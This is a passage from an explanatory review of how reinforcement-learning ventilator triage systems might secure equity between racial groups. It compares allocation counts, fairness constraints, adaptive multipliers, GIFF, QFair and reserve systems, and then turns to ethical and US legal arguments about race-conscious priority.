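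Storing only differences is attractive because they stay small as long as the policy keeps correcting them, whereas totals grow whatever the policy does. FairQCM kept such a record in the lending simulation. For the doughnuts, Alamdari and colleagues also tried a memory that returned to zero whenever all the totals were equal. This reset would rarely happen with four patient groups of different sizes, because their allocation rates would almost never be exactly equal. Differences are also not enough to calculate the ventilator system's KL penalty, so the designer would need a different penalty, such as the sum of the squared differences.

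### Equal months and an unequal spring

Resetting the counts on fixed dates keeps them small, but groups that fare equally in every period can still fare very unequally overall. For example, if the shortage is severe in March, when most patients come from group A, and mild in April, when most come from group B, then group A will receive the resource at a lower rate over the two months even if the groups' rates are equal within each month.

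| | Group A | Group B | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 18 of 90 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 100% |
| April | 9 of 10 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) | 100% |
| Both months | 27 of 100 (27%) | 83 of 100 (83%) | 33% |

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar counterexample. A fairness shield is a program that monitors another program's decisions and overrides some of them to keep the difference between two groups' rates below a limit. The paper proves that a shield that meets the limit in every period also meets it over all the periods combined, provided that the two groups make equal numbers of requests within each period.

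That condition never held in their tests, which used standard data sets on income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing. Each run had ten periods of 50 decisions. A shield that started afresh each period still met the demographic parity limit about 96% of the time. One that used the earlier record always met it, and usually lost less accuracy because it overrode fewer decisions. Failures like the one in the table are possible but may be uncommon when the mix of people is fairly steady. Epidemics are less steady, since an outbreak can move from one community to another while the supply of machines changes.

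Carrying the record forward means recalculating the shield at the start of each period. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) explains that this is feasible, but that calculating shields in advance for every possible history is not. A hospital could similarly train a new ventilator network every month on simulated days that begin with the real counts. This would keep the counts within the training range without discarding any of the record, but old imbalances would still affect new decisions.

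Resets would also make the equity penalty's influence depend on the date. It would be strongest just after a reset, when the counts are small. The penalty would give the policy little incentive to correct an imbalance just before a reset, because the counts are about to be cleared.

### Does forgetting cancel a debt?

One objection to forgetting past allocations is that a gap can fade from the counts even if the hospital does nothing to make up for it. Group B received 72 fewer ventilators, but with γₚ = 0.99, the record of that gap nearly vanishes within a year. A hospital could even treat a group badly and then wait for the record to fade.

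Kumar and Yeoh defend discounting older allocations partly by citing psychological research, which finds that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. That research describes how people judge fairness, but it doesn't show that a hospital should judge it the same way. They also write that full recall, which applies no discount, is especially relevant in long-term health care and education funding, where correcting historical disparities is crucial.

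Their better argument concerns late arrivals. If Alice is the only recipient for the first ten steps, she receives everything. When Bob joins at step 11, a program with a complete record of past allocations favours him until his total equals hers, even though Alice took nothing from him while he was absent.

Allocation rates avoid this problem because a group that makes no requests has no unmet ones, so it gains no priority while it is absent. But timing can still make a group look underserved when it wasn't, as in the March and April example. With full totals, the policy would favour group A in May because of a gap of 56 percentage points, although the hospital had treated both groups alike in each month. Discounting would shrink this error over time but not prevent it. A better record would compare each group with the overall rate on the same day, and add up how many more or fewer ventilators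 the group received than that rate would have given it. In March, group A would have been due 20% of 90, or 18 ventilators, which is what it got.

Discounting also removes less from the counts than the objection suggests, because an imbalance fades only after it stops. If a biased severity score led a hospital to give group B 1.2 fewer ventilators a day than group A, and the hospital kept using the score, the discounted gap at γₚ = 0.99 would level off at 120 ventilators, and the equity term would still push the policy strongly toward correcting it.

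Organ allocation already takes past transfers between countries into account. In 1996, Eurotransplant, which allocates donated kidneys across several European countries, introduced a points system designed partly to balance the number of kidneys crossing borders. According to *Kidney allocation in Eurotransplant*, a review one year later found that the system had corrected the imbalances. The national balance is still one of the scoring criteria listed in *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany*. A country that has sent more kidneys abroad than it has received has an obvious claim to kidneys in return, because its own donors supplied them. Patients do not supply ventilators, so a claim on behalf of a demographic group needs a different justification.

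### Where the counts start

Li and colleagues do not state what values the counts start from, whether they return to zero during training, or whether the network receives them as raw numbers. Their list of settings includes no scaling for the counts and no length for a training run.

Their published algorithm sets up the simulated hospital once, before the first round of training, and never resets it. If they ran it exactly as printed, filling the store would take nearly 44 simulated years and about 192,000 requests. The 15-month test, with 5,271 patients, would then fall within the first 3% of the training range if its counts started at zero. If the training counts instead went back to zero every few months, most of the test would lie beyond the training range. We can't tell from the network's good DPR which happened, since a fixed preference might have achieved it without the counts.

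A hospital using the system for the first time would naturally start its counts at zero. Starting from zero in a second wave leaves out the first wave's allocations, even if the counts never reset afterwards. It also makes the early rates erratic. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) deals with this by allowing a burn-in, an initial period during which the fairness target does not apply. In one of its examples, two companies should each get half of the advertisements, give or take 10 percentage points. With a fair coin, the share of heads falls outside that range about a third of the time after 10 tosses, but rarely after 100.

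A hospital with 12 requests a day would complete a burn-in of 100 patients in just over a week, but reaching 100 Asian patients would take nearly seven months, longer than many waves last. The hospital could instead start every group with the same invented history, such as 20 requests and 15 ventilators. If the first Asian patient were then refused a ventilator, the group's rate would fall from 75% to 71%, instead of being set to zero and making the KL penalty infinite. Real patients would soon outnumber the invented ones in the larger groups, but in the Asian group this would take about six weeks.

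## Can the same equity be reached without counts in the state?

A policy can treat groups equally on average without a record of past allocations. It generally needs one to keep the groups' rates close during a particular shortage, but the record doesn't have to be in the state the network learns from. It can be a number that shifts the ranking, or a count of the ventilators the hospital has given out from a reserved share.

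### A limit on the average gap

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, treat fairness as a constraint instead of a part of the reward. The problem is to

maximise *R*(π), subject to |*ρ*_A(π) − *ρ*_B(π)| ≤ ε

where π is the policy, *R*(π) is its expected total reward, *ρ*_A(π) and *ρ*_B(π) are the rates at which it is expected to favour members of each group, and ε is the largest gap allowed. These are all averages over possible runs, so the constraint secures expected parity but not realised parity.

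For small problems, a linear programme can find the exact best policy within the limit. This works because the unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the expected reward and the group rates are both weighted sums of these frequencies. The ventilator state has far too many possible values for this method. For larger problems, Wen and colleagues sample many candidate policies, move towards the ones closest to meeting the limit, and rank by reward once enough of them meet it.

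An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that makes no random choices, but Wen and colleagues prove that this can fail under a fairness constraint. Suppose every morning one ventilator comes free and two patients need it, one from group A with a survival gain of 0.7 and one from group B with a gain of 0.6. A fixed rule without memory gives every ventilator to the same group, so a rule without memory can make the expected rates equal only by tossing a coin.

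The coin toss saves 0.65 lives a day on average, compared with 0.70 if group A always wins. Alternating between the groups also saves 0.65, so in this example realised parity saves as many lives as expected parity.

Wen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated bank, where being refused a loan makes an applicant less able to repay later ones. They allowed a gap of 10 percentage points.

| Bank's policy | Bank's reward | Gap in loan rates |
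|---|---|---|
| No fairness limit | 10.43 | 42 points |
| Limit that ignores how past decisions change applicants | 10.41 | 14 points |
| Limit on the whole run | 10.40 | 10 points |
| Same chance of a loan for every applicant | 10.00 | 0 |

The limit on the whole run reduced the bank's reward by 0.3%. The last policy, which in a hospital would be a lottery, reduced it by 4% because it ignores how likely each applicant is to repay. The limit's small effect on reward may not carry over to other settings, since the researchers chose several of the simulation's parameters by hand.

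The lottery is useful when nobody trusts the simulator, because it is fair whatever the patients are like. A hospital could start with one and switch to a better policy after collecting enough data. Wen and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected gap within the limit throughout, with high probability. With ten states, two actions, one decision per person, rewards of at most 1, a 10-point limit and 95% confidence, their formula requires data from at least 4.6 billion people. Far fewer would probably be enough in practice, but then the guarantee would not apply.

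### How a constraint becomes a bonus

A Lagrange multiplier turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by putting a price on the gap. If group B is behind, the new goal is to maximise

*R*(π) + *ν* [*ρ*_B(π) − *ρ*_A(π)]

where *ν* is the multiplier. If *n*_A and *n*_B are the expected numbers of requests, each ventilator for a patient in B raises *ρ*_B by 1/*n*_B and so earns a bonus of *ν*/*n*_B. Each one for a patient in A incurs a charge of *ν*/*n*_A. These amounts stay the same however many ventilators each group has received, so the policy goes on favouring B even after it has caught up.

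In the earlier example with ten ventilators, ten patients in each group and a 30-point difference in survival gains, the right multiplier is 1.5. It raises the gain of every patient in B by 0.15 and lowers that of every patient in A by 0.15, which produces the separate cut-offs that parity requires. With the 10-point difference, an adjustment of 0.05 each way is enough.

With the bonus, a coin toss is necessary only when patients tie. On the mornings with one patient from each group, the policy always chooses A if the bonus and charge add up to less than 0.10, and always chooses B if they add up to more. At exactly 0.10 the patients tie, and the hospital has to decide how often to choose each group. In a large hospital the gains vary more, so few patients tie and there is little need to randomise.

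### Penalties can be outbid

A constraint and a penalty can lead to the same policy if the penalty has the right weight, but their effects differ when circumstances change. If the sickest patients in the next wave were mostly from one group, a penalty would allow a larger gap, because the lives lost by closing it would outweigh the penalty. A constraint would keep the gap within its limit, which would lead to more deaths.

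A constraint can also be impossible to meet. Wen and colleagues give an example in which no policy makes the groups' outcomes equal. But they prove that a fair policy always exists if the measure depends only on whether people receive the resource, because a lottery equalises the expected rates.

Realised rates are harder to constrain. When one ventilator is free and each of two groups has one patient waiting, the only way to equalise that day's rates is to treat neither patient. A strict limit on realised rates therefore needs some tolerance, or enough memory of past allocations to make up for the inequality later.

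### Equal chances at every step

A fairness limit on the average over a whole run lets a policy favour group A for 50 days and group B for the next 50. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by requiring the groups to have equal chances of a favourable decision at every step. The policy still maximises reward over the entire run. Unlike the lottery, it can distinguish between people within a group, as long as the groups' average chances match.

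Deng and colleagues' algorithm learns from repeated runs. It starts with a loose limit and tightens it as estimates improve. It also gives everyone a minimum chance of a favourable decision, and lowers that minimum over time. They prove that both the loss of reward and the violation of the limit shrink with more runs. The exact calculation is generally intractable, so they solve a relaxed version.

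This is still expected parity. The daily coin toss satisfies the constraint perfectly, although chance can still pull the groups' totals apart.

### Weights that adjust themselves

Finding the right multiplier by hand means training many policies. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, have the training program find it. The designer chooses a minimum level of fairness, *τ*, and the program repeatedly updates the weight:

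λ ← λ + η (*τ* − measured fairness)

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. The weight rises when the policy is less fair than required and falls when it is fairer, but stays between zero and a maximum.

The test concerned staff workload, not patients' access to treatment. Three simulated hospital workers had to resuscitate a patient, and fairness meant sharing the tasks equally. Fairness was measured with Jain's index, which is the square of the total workload divided by the product of the number of workers and the sum of their squared workloads. With three workers, the index is 1 when they all do the same amount and 1/3 when one of them does everything.

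| Training method | Final λ | Task success | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 83% | 0.33 |
| Fixed weight | 10 | 87% | 0.43 |
| Fixed weight | 30 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Adaptive, *τ* = 0.75 | 7.4 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Adaptive, *τ* = 0.85 | 20.0 | 86% | 0.93 |

These results are hard to interpret. At *τ* = 0.85 the weight ended at its maximum of 20 in every run, so by then the method was also using a fixed weight. Yet fixed weights of 10 and 30 produced much less equal workloads, so the difference may come from something other than the adjustment, such as the form of the penalty. At *τ* = 0.75, Ekpo and colleagues report that the policy met the constraint 99% of the time. But the average index was 0.67, which would be impossible if 99% of runs had ended at 0.75 or higher, so the 99% must measure something other than the final workloads.

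After training, the weight no longer changes. A hospital could instead keep adjusting it while allocating ventilators, but the weight would then be a record of past allocations.

To see why, let *b* be a bonus for patients in group B. After each contested ventilator, the hospital adds η to *b* if the machine went to group A and subtracts η if it went to B. If the bonus starts at zero, it always equals

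*b* = η*D*

where *D* is group A's lead in ventilators, as before. The multiplier is the tally in different units.

The same idea works for allocation rates. Suppose the target is to meet 70% of requests. For each group, the hospital adds 0.7η to the bonus for every request and subtracts η for every ventilator allocated. The bonus for group *k* is then η(0.7*n*ₖ − *m*ₖ), which is η times the group's shortfall in ventilators. A group with 50 requests and 30 ventilators is 5 short. The hospital can use this single number to decide whom to favour, but cannot recover the group's allocation rate from it.

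Unlike a fixed bonus, this one can control the realised gap. On the mornings with gains of 0.7 and 0.6, if η is 0.02 and ties go to A, group A gets the first six ventilators, which raises the bonus to 0.12. Group B gets the seventh, the bonus falls to 0.10, and the groups alternate from then on. Group A's lead then stays at five or six ventilators however long the shortage lasts. A larger η would shrink the lead, but would also let a small imbalance outweigh a larger difference in prognosis.

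If the bonus for B could not go below zero, it would not reflect how far B had pulled ahead, and the hospital would start favouring B again as soon as A received the next ventilator.

### Adding fairness to existing Q-values

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, keep the counts out of the learning. Their method, GIFF, starts with Q-values trained only for total benefit and keeps a running total of what each person or group has received. For each possible allocation, it adds the Q-value to the recipient's total and calculates the fairness gain, which is how much a chosen measure of fairness would rise.

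An allocation to someone already well off may have a positive fairness gain just because it makes one person better off. GIFF therefore makes a correction. It compares the gain with the average gain if another eligible recipient had the resource instead, and multiplies the difference by how much the recipient prefers this action to their worst one. The final score is

(1 − β) × Q-value + β × (fairness gain + δ × correction)

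where β sets the weight on fairness and δ the strength of the correction. The system then chooses the allocation with the highest total score that the supply allows.

Suppose the measure of fairness is the sum of the logarithms of the groups' totals, and that ventilators have so far saved 40 people in group A and 30 in group B. The next patient in A has a survival gain of 0.7 and the next in B has 0.6. Treating the patient from A raises the measure by 0.0173, and treating the patient from B raises it by 0.0198. Without the correction, GIFF chooses the patient from B only if β is above about 0.976. Fairness would therefore hardly affect the choice at β = 0.5, a setting that a committee might take to give fairness and lives equal weight.

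Kumar and Yeoh prove that, for four common fairness measures, the gains calculated for each recipient separately add up to no more than the true gain from allocating to all of them at once. The proof assumes accurate Q-values and a separate total for each recipient, so it doesn't cover several patients from one group treated on the same morning. Adding one survivor to a total of 30 raises its logarithm by 0.0328, so two survivors counted separately appear to add 0.0656, but going from 30 to 32 adds only 0.0645. When GIFF ranks all of a morning's patients using the same counts, it can therefore overcorrect in the same way as Li and colleagues' network.

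They also prove that raising β never lowers the estimated fairness gain in a given round. This doesn't guarantee that a higher β makes the groups more equal over months, because each round changes what is available in the next.

The tests covered three kinds of allocation:

- In a simulation of 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan on a busy morning, GIFF generally gave a better balance between fairness and the number of passengers served than an earlier method designed for ride-sharing. At high fairness weights, one version of the earlier method made drivers' numbers of trips less equal than no correction at all.
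- In data on homeless households, the researchers defined groups by each of 38 characteristics in turn. For 90% of them, GIFF could reduce inequality in the predicted rate of return to homelessness by 60%.
- In a game with one job, four workers and 100 steps, each handover wasted a step. One worker keeping the job produced 100 units, constant turn-taking produced 50, and the best equal plan produced 96. GIFF came close to 96 with suitable settings.

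In the job game, the worker with the job would never give it up without the correction, even at β = 1, because keeping it always had a positive fairness gain. But Kumar and Yeoh found the good settings by trying many values of β and δ on the same game, and a hospital would have to find its own in a simulator.

### Reweighting a frozen policy

Siddique and colleagues also leave the original policy unchanged, but train a second network, QFair, to score actions for fairness. It takes the current state and each group's accumulated rewards, and estimates how much each action would improve a measure of welfare by the end of the run. The system multiplies this estimate by a weight and adds it to the original policy's score for the action. QFair learns from recorded runs of the original policy with some random actions mixed in. Changing the measure of welfare requires retraining QFair, but changing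 the weight does not.

Two features could make QFair overcorrect. The second network estimates the future as if the original policy made all later decisions. If that policy favours White patients, each correction looks more valuable than it is, because later corrections would also help close the gap. The system also rescales the fairness scores at each step to have the same spread across actions. With only two actions, the scores become +1 and −1, so a lead of one ventilator affects the choice as strongly as a lead of fifty.

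The tests do not show overcorrection, though. In a simulated farm with four crops, fairness meant balanced harvests. The original policy, trained with a standard learning algorithm called PPO, earned 700 points, almost all from one crop. QFair raised the total to 804, but 90% still came from one crop and the worst crop earned 0.03. A policy retrained from scratch for fairness with PPO earned 483, with 52 from the worst crop. Retraining wasn't always better, since the policy retrained with another algorithm, A2C, still earned nearly everything from one crop.

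QFair did much better in a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, where it produced the most balanced populations of all the methods and kept total reward competitive. It may have done worse on the farm because the original policies there hardly ever harvested the neglected crops, which gave it little to work with. A triage policy that already treated 72% of Black patients would be a better starting point.

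### Setting some ventilators aside

Economists have proposed a method that needs no learning. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, trace many problems with triage protocols to the use of one priority list for every ventilator. If health workers come first on that list, they have priority for all the ventilators. New York and Minnesota decided against such a priority because it might leave no ventilators for anyone else. A single list based on individual characteristics also can't control how many ventilators each group gets.

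A reserve system divides the supply into categories, each with its own number of units and priority list. Sönmez's *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) suggests that New York could have kept its SOFA ranking for most ventilators and given health workers priority for a fraction of them. The division is for accounting only, so no particular machine belongs to a category. A hard reserve limits its units to the intended group, while a soft reserve lets anyone receive units that the group does not need, which prevents ventilators from standing idle.

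The number of beds a reserve gives a group depends on whether the hospital fills the reserved beds or the open beds first. Pathak, Persad and colleagues (2022), in *Reserve System Design for Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic*, show this with 100 intensive-care beds, 80 essential workers and 120 other patients with similar prospects. If the hospital reserves 20 beds for the workers and fills the open beds first, the workers get 52 beds in total. If it fills the reserved beds first, they get 40, the same as with no reserve.

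The same thing happens with the ten ventilators and twenty patients from the earlier example. Each cell below shows the split between groups A and B and the expected lives saved.

| Rule | 10-point difference | 30-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 6–4, 7.55 lives | 8–2, 6.95 lives |
| Two reserved for B, filled first | 6–4, 7.55 | 8–2, 6.95 |
| Two reserved for B, filled last | 5–5, 7.50 | 7–3, 6.90 |
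| Five reserved for B, filled first | 5–5, 7.50 | 5–5, 6.50 |

With the 10-point difference, reserving two ventilators doesn't change who is treated if the hospital fills them first, because they go to patients in B who would have been treated anyway. If it fills the eight open ventilators first, three go to B, and the two reserved ones bring B's total to five.

The reserve filled first is called a minimum guarantee. It ensures that the group actually receives a certain number of ventilators, as long as enough of its patients need them. To secure equal rates as well, the hospital would have to adjust the reserve to the mix of requests.

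Ventilators also come free a few at a time. If a fifth of them are reserved and three come free this morning, the hospital has to carry a fraction over to the next day. It could instead reserve every fifth machine and remember only its place in a cycle of five. This takes much less memory than cumulative counts, but the hospital would not know whether a group had fallen behind on the unreserved machines.

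Pathak and colleagues prove that filling a group's soft reserve later never reduces the number of its members who are treated, if there are at most five categories and nobody belongs to more than one group with a reserve. They also give an example with six categories in which filling the reserve later does reduce that number. Reserves for Li and colleagues' four racial and ethnic groups plus an open category would make five categories, but separate reserves for men and women in each group would exceed the limit.

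More than a dozen American states and local authorities used reserves for COVID vaccines. Massachusetts planned a 20% reserve for hard-hit areas, filled after the open category, and Connecticut announced a 25% minimum guarantee based on social vulnerability. Most plans defined the categories by place, age or occupation; whether the law permits using race is a separate question. Vaccines are easier to divide because a batch arrives together and nobody has to give a dose back.

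### What each method needs

| Method | Record during use | Equality it secures | Changing the target | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in the state | *n* and *m* for each group | Realised parity encouraged, not guaranteed | Retrain | The counts, but not how the network uses them |
| Constraint on expected rates (Wen and colleagues) | None | Expected parity within ε, if the model is right | Solve again | The bonus for each group, if stated |
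| Constraint at every step (Deng and colleagues) | None | Expected parity at each step, after enough training | Solve again | Each group's chances |
| Multiplier updated during use | One number per group | A limited realised gap, if the groups keep competing for machines | Change a setting | The bonus and why it changed |
| GIFF (Kumar and Yeoh) | Running totals | Realised parity encouraged; guarantees for single rounds | Change β or δ | The formula, but not the Q-values |
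| QFair (Siddique and colleagues) | Running totals | Realised parity encouraged, not guaranteed | Change the weight, or retrain the second network for a new measure | The totals, but not the fairness estimates |
| Reserve system (Pathak and colleagues) | Units used in each category | A realised minimum number | Change the reserve | The categories and cut-offs |

A hospital with a network trained only to save lives could combine the most practical parts of these methods by adding a published bonus to each patient's estimated benefit. The bonus would depend on how many ventilators short the patient's group is, and the hospital would update it after every allocation. This would require no retraining and would avoid ranking a whole morning's patients on the same counts.

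The hospital would lose the ability to plan ahead. A network trained with the counts could learn to wait before correcting a small imbalance if underserved patients with better prospects were likely to arrive soon. A bonus added afterwards can't take those future arrivals into account. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on ventilator records, so it is unknown how many lives such planning would save.

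## Should a patient's priority depend on how others in the group were treated?

Suppose one ventilator is free and two patients need it, one from group A and one from group B. Each has a 60% chance of surviving with it and no chance without it. The hospital has so far met 80% of requests from group A and 60% of those from group B, so it gives the ventilator to the patient from group B, and the patient from group A dies.

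The choice doesn't change the expected number of deaths, because the two patients had the same prospects. But it favors the patient from group B because the hospital refused other people in that group, most of whom are now dead and get nothing from the correction. The patient from group A had no part in the hospital's past decisions, but loses out because it treated other people in group A. A coin toss would have given both patients an equal chance.

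### What the hospital might owe to a group

One defence is that the policy is fair when judged from before the shortage, when nobody knows which group will fall behind. If the groups are alike and start level, favouring whichever group is behind gives every future patient the same chance of a ventilator as a coin toss would, and spreads ventilators more evenly between the groups. The patient from group A has then, in effect, lost a lottery that was drawn earlier. This defence works if fairness depends on each person's chance at the outset. But by the time the two patients arrive, the doctors know which of them the rule will choose.

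People also expect a public service to treat communities equally over time. If a fire brigade answered 80% of calls from one district and 60% from another, residents of the second district could reasonably complain, even if the brigade could defend each decision. They would want better service from now on, although it would come too late for anyone whose house had already burned down. The same argument can be made for group B's future patients. But the analogy is weaker in a shortage, because the brigade might buy another fire engine, while the hospital can only take the ventilator from someone else.

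In *Affirmative action in healthcare resource allocation*, Zohny, Davies and Wilkinson (2022) ask whether the usual arguments for affirmative action in jobs and education also apply to ventilators and vaccines. They distinguish a weak form, which removes bias and barriers so that similar patients have equal chances, from a strong form, which gives preference to a disadvantaged racial group. They find the weak form compelling and focus mostly on the strong one. It is meant mainly to correct past and present injustice, either by restoring equal opportunity or, more controversially, by compensating people beyond that.

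The counts serve the aim of correcting injustice only loosely, because they record what one hospital has done since it started counting, and using them can favour any group. In the Rochester simulation by Herington and colleagues, most protocols gave ventilators to Black and Hispanic patients more often than to White patients, so using the counts would have shifted ventilators towards White patients. Someone who wants to make up for racism would oppose that shift, while someone who thinks a hospital owes every group equal service would have to support it.

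In *Point*, one half of a published debate, White, Lo and Peek (2022) argue that triage based only on prognosis worsens health disparities even if hospitalised patients of every race have the same prognosis. For example, two communities of the same size might have different needs, with 200 people needing a ventilator in the poorer one and 100 in the richer one. If the hospital treats half of each group, 100 people in the poorer community go without, compared with 50 in the richer one. The allocation rates are equal, so the counts would show nothing to correct. White and colleagues' argument supports giving disadvantaged patients extra priority, beyond equal allocation rates.

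The argument from biased scores is stronger, because it gives the patient from group B a claim of their own. If a severity score overstates how sick Black patients are, a Black patient who seems to have the same prospects as a White patient has better ones, and favouring the Black patient corrects a mistake about that person. But the argument holds only if bias caused the gap. The two-hospital study *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* found no significant link between race and priority, and in a small group a gap of ten points in a month can easily be chance. If it was chance, the hospital wronged nobody and has no mistake to correct.

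When a hospital knows why a score is biased, it should fix the score. Leaving creatinine out of SOFA, for example, helps the patients whose kidney function the score misjudges, whereas a preference based on past allocation counts also helps patients whom the score judged correctly. The counts are more useful when a gap persists and nobody can explain it.

### Equal treatment and crude categories

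Vogelstein and Krishnamurthi (2023), in *Equity and COVID-19 treatment allocation*, reject giving priority to disadvantaged racial groups or to people of low socioeconomic status. They criticise the two main defences, that group membership indicates medical need and that priority remedies unjust social conditions, and argue that there are also compelling moral reasons against such schemes. The counts of past allocations don't depend on the first defence, since a person's race is not evidence that they need a ventilator more than another patient in respiratory failure. They are closer to the second. The main problem with that defence, as the case at the start of this section shows, is that the remedy goes to someone other than the person harmed.

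Steuwer and Eyal (2023), in *Ethical and legal race-responsive vaccine allocation*, make a similar distinction. If members of a group face a higher risk from COVID, vaccinating them earlier prevents more illness, just as vaccinating diabetics earlier does. Using vaccines to make up for general injustice is harder to justify. For example, the many disadvantages women face don't obviously justify screening a woman for colon cancer before a man with the same risk. For vaccines, the argument from risk is usually enough. It doesn't apply to ventilators, because the two patients are already critically ill and have equal prospects.

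Using race also requires crude categories. A wealthy, healthy member of group B gains priority because the hospital refused poorer members. Someone has to decide how to classify a patient with parents from two groups, and a patient who needs a ventilator may be too sick to say how they identify. Zohny and colleagues reply that affirmative action in other areas has the same problem, and that other triage criteria also have vague boundaries. But doctors can reassess a patient's frailty at the bedside, while the patient's recorded race may be what a clerk entered years ago.

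Conklin, in *Legality of Explicit Racial Discrimination in the Distribution of Lifesaving COVID-19 Treatments* (2022), gives an example from New York's guidance on antiviral drugs. A healthy, rich Black person aged 24 met the requirement for higher risk, but a poor White person aged 64 with no medical conditions did not, although people aged 50–64 were 25 times as likely to die of COVID as people aged 18–29. Conklin also predicts that such rules will cause racial resentment and reduce trust in public health advice, while supporters of equity in triage expect unequal access to reduce trust. Both effects are plausible, and either could keep people away from hospitals.

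A survey gives some idea of what the public would accept. Kappes, Zohny and colleagues (2022), in *Race and resource allocation*, reminded 2,580 adults in the United States and Britain that COVID killed members of racial minorities at higher rates, then asked them to choose between a White patient and one from a racial minority. Half allocated ventilators and half vaccines.

| Choice when medical prospects or risks are equal | Ventilator | Vaccine |
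|---|---|---|
| Minority patient | 14.8% | 43.6% |
| Toss a coin | 68.9% | 49.2% |
| White patient | 16.2% | 7.2% |

Among British participants from ethnic minorities, 24.4% gave the ventilator to the minority patient and 72.1% tossed a coin, so even the group that would benefit mostly preferred chance. But nobody told the participants that the hospital had been refusing minority patients more often, and knowing this might have changed their answers. People who object to favoring a race may still accept correcting for the hospital's own past decisions.

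### A tie-breaker or an override

Zohny and colleagues think it may be justifiable to use race to choose between two patients with an identical prognosis, or when a patient is close to the threshold for intensive care. Their example is a score that Britain's National Health Service considered early in the pandemic but never used. The score went up to 28, and patients above 8 would not have received invasive ventilation. Subtracting one point for patients from a disadvantaged group would make someone with a score of 9 eligible, but not someone with a score of 12.

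They would not let race outweigh a much worse prognosis, or let one patient use a ventilator for so long that several others go without. The second limit matters because Hispanic patients at Northwestern stayed on ventilators longer than White patients. If Hispanic patients were behind in past allocations, the counts could favour someone whose long stay would keep several later patients from getting a ventilator.

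Li and colleagues' equity weight of 1,000 does much more than break ties, because early in a shortage it can outweigh any difference in prognosis. Their experiment detected no overall loss of survival, but that doesn't address the objection of a patient who was denied a ventilator despite having much better prospects than the person who received it.

A true tie-breaker needs a definition of a tie. A network that scores patients on 38 features will almost never give two of them exactly the same value, so the hospital must decide how close two values have to be to count as tied. Suppose it treats survival gains within five percentage points as equal. Choosing the patient with the smaller gain then loses at most 0.05 expected lives. Compared with tossing a coin, using the counts loses no more lives on average, unless the patient from the group that is behind usually has the smaller gain.

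Ties are so common under New York's protocol that the tie-breaker would have a lot of influence. Replacing the protocol's lottery with the counts would give the hospital many chances to close a gap between groups without changing the official priority bands. This version is probably the easiest to defend on grounds of survival, though it still takes a fair chance away from the patient who loses the tie-break.

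### What American law allows

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act extends the ban to health programmes and adds sex, age and disability. Nearly every American hospital takes federal money, so these laws apply to private hospitals as well as public ones. Public hospitals must also follow the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

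The Section 1557 regulations, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), cover any "patient care decision support tool", automated or not, including both a neural network and a paper SOFA chart. A hospital must not discriminate through such a tool. Since May 2025 it must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Li and colleagues' plain network already uses each patient's race and ethnicity, so a hospital would have these duties even without adding the counts of past allocations.

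*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter about the rule from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, gives a crisis triage flowchart as an example of a tool that could discriminate. It describes race as a "more suspect" input than age, which more often has a clinical purpose. It also suggests auditing tools in real use and letting staff override them. Counting requests and ventilators by race would suit such an audit. Using the same counts to choose the next patient is legally very different, because race then affects what happens to an individual.

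The regulations also let hospitals take voluntary steps to overcome the effects of limited participation by a racial group, but the steps must be "nondiscriminatory". When the government finds that a hospital has discriminated, it can order a remedy for the people affected, including those who would have taken part without the discrimination. In the case of ventilators, most of those people are dead, and the regulations do not clearly authorise helping other members of their group instead.

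The rule is still in force. In June 2026, HHS (2026) announced that a federal court had struck down the rule's gender identity provisions and that the core protections remained. It is less certain how strictly the department will enforce the duties on tools. The American College of Radiology noted in 2025 that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear.

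### From college admissions to ventilators

In June 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard is private, so the Court judged its program under Title VI, using the same test that the Constitution sets for public bodies. Under that test, called strict scrutiny, an institution that treats people differently by race must have a compelling reason and must use race no more than that reason requires.

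Several of the Court's objections apply to the counts. It called admissions zero-sum because an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others, which is even clearer with a ventilator. It also criticised broad categories such as "Asian" and objected that the universities' programmes had no logical end. A hospital could reply that its preference stops whenever the groups' rates are equal, but the Court considers matching racial proportions for its own sake to be unconstitutional racial balancing. That makes demographic parity by race a risky target to write into a reward.

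A hospital might do better by arguing that it is remedying its own discrimination. Conklin draws three conditions for this argument from a 2021 appeals court decision on pandemic relief money. The policy must target a specific episode of past discrimination, there must be evidence that the discrimination was intentional, and the government must have taken part in it. A public hospital's own counts could help with the first and third conditions, because they show where and when a gap arose. They would rarely meet the second, because a difference in rates can support a claim of intent but isn't enough by itself.

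Even then, the hospital would have to show that no race-neutral alternative would work. Correcting a biased score is an obvious alternative. The hospital's case would therefore be strongest if a large gap persisted after it had corrected the score and tried other neutral measures.

The ruling was about universities, and Steuwer and Eyal point out that the Supreme Court had no direct precedent on allocating medical resources partly by race. The nearest disputes concern scarce COVID drugs. In late 2021 and early 2022, New York, Utah and Minnesota gave race some weight in deciding who should get them. Utah awarded points for 14 risk factors, and being anything other than non-Hispanic White earned twice as many as hypertension or congestive heart failure. Minnesota gave two points for race, as many as for morbid obesity, but removed race from its system in January 2022.

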